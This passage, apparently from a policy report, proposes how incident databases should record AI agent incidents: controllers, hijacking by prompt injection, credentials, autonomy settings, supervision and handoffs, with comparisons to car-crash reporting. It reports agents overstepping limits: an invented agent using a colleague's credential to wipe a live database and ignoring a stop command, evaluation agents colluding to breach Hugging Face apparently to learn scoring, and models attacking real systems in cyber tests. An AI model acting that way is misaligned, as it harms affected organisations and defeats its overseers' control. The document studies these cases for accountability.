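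The model developer, the software maker and the deployer may each add standing instructions, so the record should show who wrote each one. Otherwise, an investigator may blame the model for following an instruction that the deployer added.

Sub-agents need their own entries because they can have different permissions and may see only part of the task. Suppose the shop's agent had passed the deletion to a sub-agent with the instruction "clear the orders table". The sub-agent would have been the controller when the deletions began, but the parent agent would have left out the word "staging". A record that listed both as "the agent" would not show which of them did what.

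### Hijacked agents

An outsider can redirect an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool description. Ezell and colleagues cite a test of Microsoft 365 Copilot in which security researchers put malicious instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

It is not obvious whom to name as the controller in such a case. Naming the agent is correct because it selected each action, but the same entry would also describe an agent that went wrong without outside influence. Naming the outsider suggests something like remote control, although a person who plants text on a web page may not know which agent will read it or be able to steer that agent afterwards.

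The best solution is probably a separate category for agent instances redirected by an outsider. The agent remains the controller, and the record adds whose instructions it was following. Like Waymo's remote staff, the outsider gives guidance that the system can accept or reject, but the outsider has no right to give it.

An incident should be recorded as a hijacking only if there is evidence that the agent read planted instructions and then changed its actions in line with them. If the agent read the instructions but carried on with its task, the record should show an attempted hijacking. Relying on a web page with an outdated price does not count as hijacking. Ezell and colleagues likewise distinguish false or misleading content from text that makes an agent disregard its user's instructions.

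Companies would have a reason to overuse this category, because it shifts attention to an outsider. A form could require the planted text itself, or an explanation of why it is unavailable. It should accept "unknown" for the outsider's identity, since many attackers will never be found. Choosing this category would not clear the agent's makers of responsibility. Ezell and colleagues point out that one successful injection can involve both a malicious web page and a failure to filter what the agent reads, and the software maker is responsible for fixing the filtering.

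### Identifiers, credentials and chains of authority

Even when the categories are clear, an investigator has to find out which agent acted. In the shop's case, the live database's log would probably show the deletions under the colleague's credential, so an investigator with only this log might suspect the colleague.

An agent identifier would help identify the controller. Cars already have an identifier, the vehicle identification number (VIN). Before publishing a report, NHTSA removes the last six characters of the VIN because they could help identify people involved in the crash. It then adds its own code to show whether the same vehicle appears in other reports, since different cars can share a shortened VIN. In the Houston case, Platform Aeronaut matched the shortened VIN to 30 cars. An AI incident database could use the same method to link reports without publishing a customer's account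 details.

A car keeps its VIN for life, but an agent instance may exist for only a few minutes before a new copy takes the next task. An instance identifier alone therefore can't reveal a pattern across incidents. A report also has to record what stays the same between sessions: the model version, the agent software version and the deployer's configuration.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up information about the system. A victim who didn't know who ran an agent could still use the identifier to record in an incident report which agent had acted.

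An identifier shows which agent is present, and a credential shows what it may do. Many online services use credentials called tokens, which a program presents with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of letting one party act for another. With impersonation, a database could not tell an engineer's agent from the engineer. With delegation, the token would name both the engineer and the agent acting for them.

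The standard also allows a token to list earlier actors. Suppose the engineer authorises a coding agent, which then passes work to a sub-agent. The sub-agent's token could contain:

| Part of the token | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person represented | Engineer |
| Current actor | Sub-agent |
| Earlier actor | Coding agent |

An incident record could directly copy this simple authorisation chain. The service receiving the token decides whether to grant access based on the person represented and the current actor. The chain includes earlier actors only for information, but an investigator would want that information.

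*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach for agents. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has authorised the agent to do. A record based on these tokens could show whether an action fell within the authority the user had given.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. The centre asked for comments on questions such as how to delegate access and how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. In the same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards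 Initiative, which also covers agent identity. A concept paper sets no requirements, so it gives incident databases no identifier they can demand. For now, an incident form would have to accept whatever identifier the operator's logs use and include a field for who issued it.

Better credentials would still leave gaps. A hijacked agent presents a genuine token, and its chain of authority looks the same as before the hijacking. The shop's agent left its chain when it picked up the colleague's credential. A chain can show whose authority an agent was using, but somebody has to compare the chain with the agent's actions to see whether that authority covered them.

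### Hundreds of agents in one break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 agents joined the attack.

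A database could record this case by operator, by run (a group of agents launched together with the same task and settings) or by agent.

| Unit of record | Number of records | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | One | Hides how many agents took part |
| Run | One for each group | Hides differences between agents in a group |
| Agent | About 700 | Makes one break-in look like hundreds |

Whether records are filed by agent or by operator would greatly affect the statistics. Filing a record for each attacking agent would have made the AI Incident Database almost half again as large as it was in June 2026. Filing by operator would avoid this, but the record would look much like one for a single agent that had broken into a single account.

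One solution is to copy the structure of police crash data, which has separate levels for the crash, each vehicle and each person. A database of agent incidents could have one record for the break-in, naming OpenAI as operator, and a linked record for each run. Individual agents would need their own entries only if they played a distinct part, for example by gaining access first or by telling others how, and a count would be enough for the rest. Software that searches logs for the decisive step may help identify the agents that played a distinct part.

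The database should also count agents that could have joined an attack but did not. If 700 out of 710 agents in a group joined, that would suggest a different problem from 700 out of 100,000. Studying the agents that held back may also help explain why the others joined.

Authorisation chains would reveal less here than in the shop's case. Every agent's chain would lead back to OpenAI, but none would show how one agent influenced another through the message board. The agents on the board were not each other's sub-agents unless one had formally passed work to another. The schema therefore needs a field for messages from other agents that changed an agent's behaviour. Such a case resembles a hijacking, except that the text comes from another agent with the same operator.

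METR also concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. This finding could be very useful for preventing another attack, but it explains why the agents acted, so it belongs in the analysis, not the controller field.

### The company behind the agent

Some readers will object that the controller field should always name a person or a company. An agent runs because somebody started it, it has no money to pay for damage, and a form that lists it as the actor could encourage its operator to blame the software for the harm.

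This worry has some basis. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

But the tribunal could accept that the chatbot had written the answer and still hold the airline responsible for it. Similarly, in the Hugging Face case, METR described the agents' conduct in August, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A detailed account of what the agents did is more likely to help such a claim than to hurt it, because it can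 show what the safeguards failed to stop.

Naming only the company would also make the record much less useful. The entry for the break-in would be "OpenAI" whether an employee had typed the commands, one agent had acted alone or 700 had taken part. Those events would call for different remedies, but a researcher could not tell them apart from the record.

The objection does justify a rule that a form should accept an agent as controller only if the reporter also names the person or organisation operating it, as Tesla's reports list both the ADS and Tesla. If nobody can identify the operator, the reporter should enter "operator unknown" and explain how they tried to find out.

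## Recording the autonomy setting

Naming an agent as the controller does not show how much freedom it had. An agent that deletes one file after its user confirms would have the same entry as an agent that deletes a thousand files overnight with nobody at work. Some incident forms include an autonomy rating to capture this difference, and the OECD's framework has a criterion for autonomy. A single rating is not enough, because it could describe any of four separate facts. The right-hand column gives all four for the invented shop case, at the moment the agent picked up the second credential.

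| Value | What it describes | In the shop's case at 10:14 |
|---|---|---|
| Design maximum | The most the product can do without a person | Run any command, with no limits |
| Deployer's limit | The most the organisation lets its staff switch on | The same, since the shop had set no policy |
| Autonomy setting | The permissions and approval rules in force | Free action within limits, chosen at 10:08 |
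| Supervision | Who was watching and able to step in | The engineer, in a meeting with a phone |

Different people can change each value without changing the others. A vendor raises the design maximum by releasing a new mode, an administrator lowers the deployer's limit by editing a policy, a user changes the setting with a keystroke, and supervision ends when the person watching leaves the room. OpenAI's rules for its own staff are an example of a deployer's limit. Its coding agent Codex has a full-access mode, but the managed configuration that OpenAI published allows only the read-only mode and the mode that confines changes to a workspace. If one of those employees had an incident, "full access" would be the right entry only for the design maximum.

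The remedies differ too. If the shop recorded only "high autonomy", a reader could not tell whether the vendor should remove a mode, the shop should forbid it, or the engineer should have stayed at the desk.

### ADS, Level 2 and the changing charts

NHTSA's original crash form already separated two of the values with its "ADS equipped" and "automation system engaged" fields. But NHTSA reports that under earlier versions of its order, companies sometimes misclassified Level 2 driver assistance systems as ADS, and vice versa. The agency is working with the companies to correct the entries.

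NHTSA does not say how many entries were wrong or why. SAE's levels probably cause some of the confusion because they depend on what the designers intend. A company testing a future driverless system with an employee supervising at the wheel might choose either label.

A wrong label can affect whether a crash enters the record. Since June 2025, for example, a tow-away alone has been enough to require a report only if the crash involved an ADS. A company that mistook its ADS for a Level 2 system could therefore omit a crash it should have reported, and readers of the public file wouldn't know it was missing.

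The change in NHTSA's charts, from the "equipped" field to the "engaged" field, had a separate effect. Suppose companies report 100 crashes:

| System in the car | System engaged | Crashes | Old chart | New chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | ADS | 50 | ADS | ADS |
| ADS | A Level 2 feature in the same car | 15 | ADS | Level 2 |
| ADS | "Unknown, see Narrative" | 5 | ADS | Left out |
| Level 2 only | Level 2 | 30 | Level 2 | Level 2 |

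The old method gives 70 ADS crashes and 30 Level 2 crashes. For the same 100 crashes, the new method gives 50 and 45 and leaves out the other five. The change in method alone makes ADS crashes appear to fall by 29% and Level 2 crashes appear to rise by 50%.

Suppose the maker of 10 of the Level 2 cars had wrongly called its system an ADS in both fields. The old chart would show 80 and 20, and the new one 60 and 35. The error would affect both charts, because a better field can still contain a wrong entry.

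Both charts are valid in principle. "Equipped" suits readers who want to know what happens to cars that can drive themselves, including when the driver chose not to use the feature or mistakenly thought it was on, while "Engaged" suits those who want to know how a system performs while it is driving. The five unknown crashes are a problem for both groups, because uncertainty about what was engaged may be most common in the most confusing crashes. NHTSA keeps such reports in a separate "Other" file, so researchers can add them back. The charts also use the latest version of each report, so a company's correction can move an old crash from one chart to the other.

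Anyone building a database of agent incidents will face the same choice. A category for "incidents involving agents that can run without approval" would cover incidents involving most coding agents on the market, regardless of which settings their users had turned on.

### Three scales for agents

SAE's levels have inspired several attempts at an equivalent for agents. Three of them show how differently careful people can divide the same ground.

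*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts SAE's scale and grades the agent by how much it can do without its principal, the person or system it acts for. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) sketches six levels based mainly on what a person has to approve. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and offers the levels to its community for comment, not as a finished standard.

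| Level | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Reavis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The system acts only as the principal dictates | The AI informs; people do everything |
| 1 | Operator: the user is in charge and the agent helps on demand | One automated task; direct oversight of the rest | A person approves each action |
| 2 | Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over | A range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take control | A person approves a plan, then the agent carries it out |
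| 3 | Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's views | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | The agent decides within boundaries and escalates the rest |
| 4 | Approver: the agent turns to the user only for blockers and consequential actions | All tasks in certain circumstances | The agent acts across a broad scope while people watch for anomalies |
| 5 | Observer: the user can only watch or switch the agent off | All tasks, without oversight | The agent sets its own goals |

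Coding the shop's agent shows how far apart they are. From 10:08 the engineer had approved a plan and turned off further prompts.

| Scale | Best fit | Reason | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4 | The agent was supposed to turn to the engineer only if something blocked it | 5, because it got round the failed login alone |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 4 | It could do the whole job within set conditions | 3, because it needed the engineer's decision on the plan |
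| Reavis | 2 | A person approved the plan and the agent carried it out | 3, because the mode let it choose any action within limits |

The agent is therefore near the top of two scales and below the middle of the third. A database field containing only "4" would be useless without the name of the scale, and an average of levels from different scales would be meaningless. Two trained coders could also disagree about the same agent on the same scale, mostly because one was considering its design and the other what it did that morning.

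The names of autonomy levels can be misread as easily as their numbers. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent whose user is an "approver" seldom asks for approval, and one that asks before every action belongs at a much lower level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which "consultant" describes the AI at Level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for the user at Level 3. If a form offered "consultant" as a permitted value, some people filling it in would mean the AI and others would mean the user.

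The three scales also have no level for an agent whose user can no longer stop it. Even at Feng and colleagues' highest level, the user has a working emergency off-switch, but in the shop's case the engineer pressed stop at 10:33 without effect. The scales also don't measure how much damage an agent could do. When the shop's agent moved from the staging database to the live one at 10:14, its level stayed the same on every scale, although it could now do far more damage.

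Kasirzadeh and Gabriel address the second point by scoring "efficacy", an agent's power to affect its surroundings, separately from autonomy. The score combines the size of the agent's effect with the kind of environment it acts in. An agent with an intermediate effect scores 2 out of 5 in a simulation and 4 in a physical environment. The separation is a good idea, but the environment categories fit software badly. Besides simulations, there are "mediated" environments, where an agent can act only through people, and "physical" ones, where it handles tangible objects. The shop's agent changed a live database directly, so its environment was neither. Reavis also wants to cross autonomy with capability, arguing that the same autonomy level means something quite different for reversible actions than for payments.

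Scales are still useful before deployment. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of companies' own agents, uses Feng and colleagues' levels and sets stricter governance for higher ones. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. An incident record could cite the certificate as evidence of the design maximum, but the certificate would not show which setting was active during the incident.

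The proposed test for assigning a level has a weakness when used for incident records. Assessors first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, and it gets Level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise, they add a little more human involvement in each round until it passes. An unreliable agent could therefore get a low level because it needs a lot of help. If a company left that agent running unattended anyway, recording the low level would be badly misleading.

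### Labels and configuration

Instead of an autonomy level, a report can record the configuration itself: the mode, the tools and credentials the agent had, any limits on money or time, and the system it was working on. Current documentation for two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, describes details that a level would leave out.

Both products have several ways to run without asking the user anything, and these differ hugely in how much the agent can do.

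| Setting | Prompts for the user | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, "dontAsk" | None | Read files and use tools approved in advance |
| Claude Code, "bypassPermissions" | Almost none | Nearly everything |
| Codex, read-only with approvals set to "never" | None | Read files |
| Codex, full access without approvals | None | Run any command, with network access |

The Claude Code entries come from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and the Codex entries from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If a form's only question were "Did a human approve the agent's actions?", the answer would be "no" for all four. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode is one of the more restrictive choices because it blocks any action that would otherwise need a prompt.

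A mode's name can also mislead. In Claude Code's settings files, the value "default" selects Manual mode, in which the agent asks before most actions. Manual used to be the usual starting mode, while Auto mode, which uses an AI reviewer, began as an optional research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By September 2026, Auto was the starting mode on some subscription plans. By late November, Anthropic had made it the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, from version 2.1.283. A report that the agent "was running in default mode" could now mean that a person was approving actions or that no person was. The version number and date would not resolve this, because the reporter might mean either the "default" setting or the starting mode.

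The settings file may not match the mode that was active. If the file selects auto mode but the session doesn't meet the requirements, Claude Code starts in Manual. In auto mode, the agent goes back to prompting the user after the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total. It returns to auto mode once the user approves the prompted action. So the report should record which mode was active and when it changed, rather than a copy of the file.

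Incident reports should record the reviewer in a separate field. In Codex, approval requests go to the user by default, but a company can send eligible ones to a reviewing agent instead without changing the name of the approval policy. The agent reviews only requests that already need approval, and actions permitted inside the sandbox go ahead without review. "Automatic review on" therefore does not mean that the agent checked the harmful action.

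Records should also distinguish enforced limits from instructions. Anthropic explains that the Claude Code software enforces permission rules, whereas instructions in a prompt influence only what the model tries to do. The distinction is slightly less clear in auto mode. If a user types "don't push", the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block the agent from uploading code. But Claude Code does not store the sentence as a rule, and the restriction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. After an incident, the user could truthfully report having forbidden the action, while the vendor could truthfully report that no rule did. Reavis makes a similar point about company policy, arguing that an instruction to work only on development systems means little if the agent can access production systems.

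For the shop's agent, a configuration record might look like this:

| Field | Entry at 10:14 |
|---|---|
| Product and version | The coding agent's name and release number |
| Permission mode | Free action within limits |
| Who chose the mode, and when | The engineer, 10:08 |
| Reviewer of actions | None |
| Tools | File editing, command line, database client |
| Credentials given for the task | Staging login |
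| Other credentials within reach | A colleague's, valid for the live database |
| Limits on spending, time or number of changes | None |
| Limits the software enforced | Changes to files in one folder only |
| Limits stated as instructions | "Clear the staging database" |
| System stated | Staging |
| System reached | Live |

The table explains the incident far better than any autonomy level could. The agent's file permissions were fairly narrow, but they did not apply to the database.

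Some of this is easy to collect. Codex can export a log that records the sandbox mode and approval policy at the start of each conversation, and whether each approval decision came from the configuration or the user. OpenAI leaves the export off by default, so a company that turns it on only after an incident will have no exported log of that incident. The log also labels the environment as development, staging or production, using a value that someone types into a settings file. If the shop had used the label, it would probably have read "staging" throughout.

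Raw configuration is specific to each product and changes every few weeks, so a regulator with reports on 50 different agents could not easily compare them. It may also expose details that help an attacker. A level is shorter and at least looks comparable. The best approach is probably to require a small set of plain fields like those above, keep the full configuration confidential, and let analysts assign levels afterwards. They can work out a level from a configuration on whichever scale they prefer, and redo the work if a better scale appears, but they cannot recover a configuration from a level.

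### How closely people watch

Supervision is the hardest of the four values to record, because a setting is only weak evidence of it. People may not read the approval prompts they are shown. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison argued that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. Someone may also be watching a system that runs without prompts.

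The best public data on this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Its researchers analysed whole Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls by other companies' agents, whose full sessions they could not follow. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. To protect privacy, a Claude model rather than a person classified the material.

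In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

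Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, although experienced users may instead have been attempting harder tasks that needed more correction. Users also did not always interrupt to rescue a failing task. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

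An incident record should not treat automatic approval as a sign of neglect. It needs separate entries for who was supposed to supervise, what that person could see, whether they had a working way to stop the agent, and when they last did anything. In the shop's case, the engineer was supposed to supervise, could see alerts on a phone, had a stop button that failed, and last acted at 10:08.

A report can compare the time since a person last acted with ordinary use. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than about 45 minutes by early January 2026, though that figure then fell somewhat. The shop agent's 27-minute run would have been extremely unusual in September but less so in January, so a fixed threshold for a "long unsupervised run" would soon go out of date.

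For the other companies' agents, Anthropic found signs of a human in the loop for 73% of tool calls. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds because, when the researchers checked the classifications, the model had sometimes found human involvement where there was none, though it was nearly always right when it found no involvement. However, a customer might have people review an agent's work later, which Anthropic could not see.

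The study also scored autonomy and risk separately from 1 to 10, and actions with higher autonomy scores did not consistently have higher risk scores. Routine checks of whether a system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Anthropic regards the scores as useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements.

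Figures like these could help researchers interpret incident counts. Suppose 60 of 100 reported incidents happened under automatic approval. If 40% of all sessions used it, the incident rate per session would be 2.25 times as high as in other sessions. If 60% of sessions used it, the two rates would be the same. Even the higher rate would not show that automatic approval caused the additional incidents, since people may use it for longer and harder jobs.

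Anthropic's percentages are unsuitable for that calculation today because they come from one company's products between late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Now that most interactive sessions start in auto mode, the share without manual approval is probably much higher. Anthropic also concludes from the study that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the interruption data provides some support for it.

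### When the stated environment is wrong

An agent's configuration can be accurate in every detail except the environment the agent is running in. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration.

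The error affected every other setting. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks in its released models, as is normal in such tests, and let each run continue for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Those choices were reasonable for an isolated exercise, but on the open internet they resulted in an unsupervised attacker. A record copied from the test plan would read "simulated environment, no internet access", which is what the evaluators intended but not what happened. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but nothing in the software enforced this.

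The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. If each run had logged both the network access it was supposed to have and the connections it made, comparing the two might have revealed the mismatch on the first day.

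The models' reasoning differed a good deal in the three cases that Anthropic studied closely:

| Model | Its written reasoning about the environment | Its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly described it as a simulation | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it |
| An internal research model | Tested the internet connection and concluded that it was a replica; later recognised that it was real | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped |
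| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

Anthropic tested whether these statements explained the behaviour by restarting the models partway through the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. None of the original prompts had specified which systems were in scope. A field for authorised targets would have exposed that omission, which the environment field alone would not.

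A separate incident shows why "test" is not enough as an entry. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Both incidents involved the same model, a cybersecurity test and no safeguards, but the network worked as planned in this one, while the other exposed a network setting that someone needed to fix.

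A schema should therefore have one field for the environment as described to the agent, including who described it, and another for the environment the agent actually reached. The agent's apparent beliefs belong in the analysis. When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. A field for the agent's beliefs would have needed correcting within six weeks, while the entries "told: no internet access" and "actual: open internet" would have stayed the same.

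## Recording handoffs

The controller and setting recorded in a report describe one moment. If control changes hands just before the harm, the controller recorded at the last moment may be someone who had almost no time to act. Crash regulators encountered this problem early because a car can return control to its driver an instant before a crash.

### The 30-second window

Under the 30-second window in NHTSA's order, a crash stays on the record even if the driver switches the automation off 10 seconds before impact. At 67 mph a car covers about 900 metres in 30 seconds, so the window usually starts before the last point at which someone could have avoided the crash.

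The 30-second window dates from the original order. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2021) already described the test as whether the system was engaged at any time in those 30 seconds or during the crash. The 2023 definition of "engaged" closed a gap in that test by covering an attempt to transfer control "even if the attempt is rejected, aborted, or underway". Suppose a driver tries to turn on lane centring shortly before a bend. The system rejects the attempt because it can't detect the lane markings, but the driver doesn't notice, lets go of the wheel and crashes. Under the original order, a manufacturer could reasonably have left this crash out because the system never steered, but it now has to include it.

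NHTSA gave only general reasons for the 2023 amendment, citing its experience of reviewing reports and the comments it had received. Walters and Watkins describe the amendment as partly a matter of writing down what companies already had to do in practice, which may also explain the new definition. The safety reason for the definition is fairly clear, because when a handoff fails, the driver may believe the car is steering while the system has left the steering to the driver.

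The wider definition makes "engaged" less precise. It now covers a system that was steering at impact, one the driver switched off 25 seconds earlier, and one that never started. An analyst has to read the narrative to tell them apart. This imprecision is tolerable for an agency deciding which crashes to investigate, but the term alone doesn't show who was in control.

### Autopilot's last second

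In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers sixteen crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. If investigators had used a form to record only who was driving at impact, they could have listed the human driver in many of these crashes.

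NHTSA did not conclude that the late handoffs were a trick to keep crashes out of Autopilot's record, and the order's reporting window would cover those crashes anyway. Other systems in the cars also reacted late. Collision warnings came on immediately before impact in most of the sixteen crashes, and automatic emergency braking then intervened in about half.

The drivers had more time to react than the interval between the handoff and the crash. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. More detailed data from eleven of the cars showed that no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before the crash. Yet all eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, which was what Autopilot checked for. Nine received no alert about their attention until the last minute before the crash, and four of those received none at all during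 their final period of Autopilot use.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) closed the investigation with a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
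|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Investigators could also establish how the driver responded in 135 incidents, and in 82% of these the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not paying enough attention and that Autopilot's design had not done enough to keep them attentive. Tesla recalled the system in December 2023. The review covered only crashes, so it can't show how often other drivers took over in time. Allegations that Autopilot was engaged can also be unreliable. Of the 956 crashes, 81 turned out to be unrelated to Autopilot or to have happened without its full engagement, and investigators could not classify another 131.

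The most useful result for an incident record is that a driver can have about 8 seconds to intervene as a supervisor but less than 1 second as the controller. The driver will look careless if the record gives only the first figure, and helpless if it gives only the second.

The review also found handoffs that drivers apparently didn't notice. In 55 of the crashes that investigators examined in detail, the driver seemed to have turned the wheel enough to switch off automatic steering while automatic speed control stayed on. In 43 of these, the crash happened less than 5 seconds later. Competing systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane centring when the driver steered and then resumed it. A record with a single controller field can't show that a car was controlling its own speed while nobody steered. The record needs a controller entry for each function, as does a record of an agent that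 keeps running commands while its user edits one of its files.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can assign responsibility for an automated system's behaviour to a human who had only limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

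One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, and they were misled because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that maintenance workers were trying to clear when the accident began.

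Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand with unreliable readings. The plane hit the water a little over four minutes later. Under a rule that counts automation as engaged only if it was active within 30 seconds of the crash, the autopilot would not have counted, and the record would have shown an ordinary crash by human pilots.

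The Autopilot crashes partly fit Elish's description. If the record contains only the final second, the driver takes the blame for a situation the system had been handling until then. However, drivers had at least 5 seconds to see the hazard in 59 of the 109 measured crashes, so many of them had a real chance to prevent the collision. In NHTSA's view, a driver's misuse of a system doesn't rule out a defect, especially if the design made that misuse foreseeable. Before calling a driver a "moral crumple zone", an investigator needs to know when each party had control, what they could see and how long they had to respond.

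### The recorder in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has written rules for a device that records much of this. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. When such a system can't continue, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it performs a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping the car, to reduce the risk.

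Each car with such a system must have a recorder that logs at least the following handoffs and attempted handoffs, along with emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures:

| Event | Reasons the recorder must distinguish |
|---|---|
| Activation | None |
| Deactivation | The driver used the off switch; steered; or braked or accelerated while holding the wheel |
| Takeover request | A planned event, such as a motorway exit; an unplanned one, such as roadworks; a driver who is unavailable, absent or unbelted; a system failure; braking, accelerating or indicating by the driver |
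| Fallback manoeuvre | None |
| Driver's input reduced or suppressed | None |

The system may suppress the driver's input if that input is about to cause a collision. Logging the suppressed input matters for attribution because it shows that a person tried to take control and the system kept control, as when the shop's engineer pressed stop without effect.

Each entry has a date and a time in hours, minutes and seconds, accurate to within one second, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version running at the time. One-second precision sounds too coarse for a system that lets go less than a second before impact. The regulation deals with this by requiring entries with the same timestamp to show their order. Suppose a system asks for help and the driver reacts late:

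| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Activation |
| 14:31:05 | Takeover request: unplanned event |
| 14:31:20 | Fallback manoeuvre |
| 14:31:24 (first) | Deactivation: driver steered |
| 14:31:24 (second) | Collision detected |

The driver was in control at impact, but had earlier ignored or missed a takeover request for 15 seconds, and the car had then begun its fallback manoeuvre. A single "controller" entry could not record this sequence. Even a log of every step would not show whether the driver was asleep, reading or trying to understand the warning.

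The UN recorder and the US order also differ on failed handoffs. The UN regulation requires the car to display a message when it refuses to activate, but a refusal is not on the list of events to record. Under the US order, a refused activation in the 30 seconds before a crash would count as engagement, while the UN recorder might have no record of it. The United States is outside the agreement behind the UN regulation.

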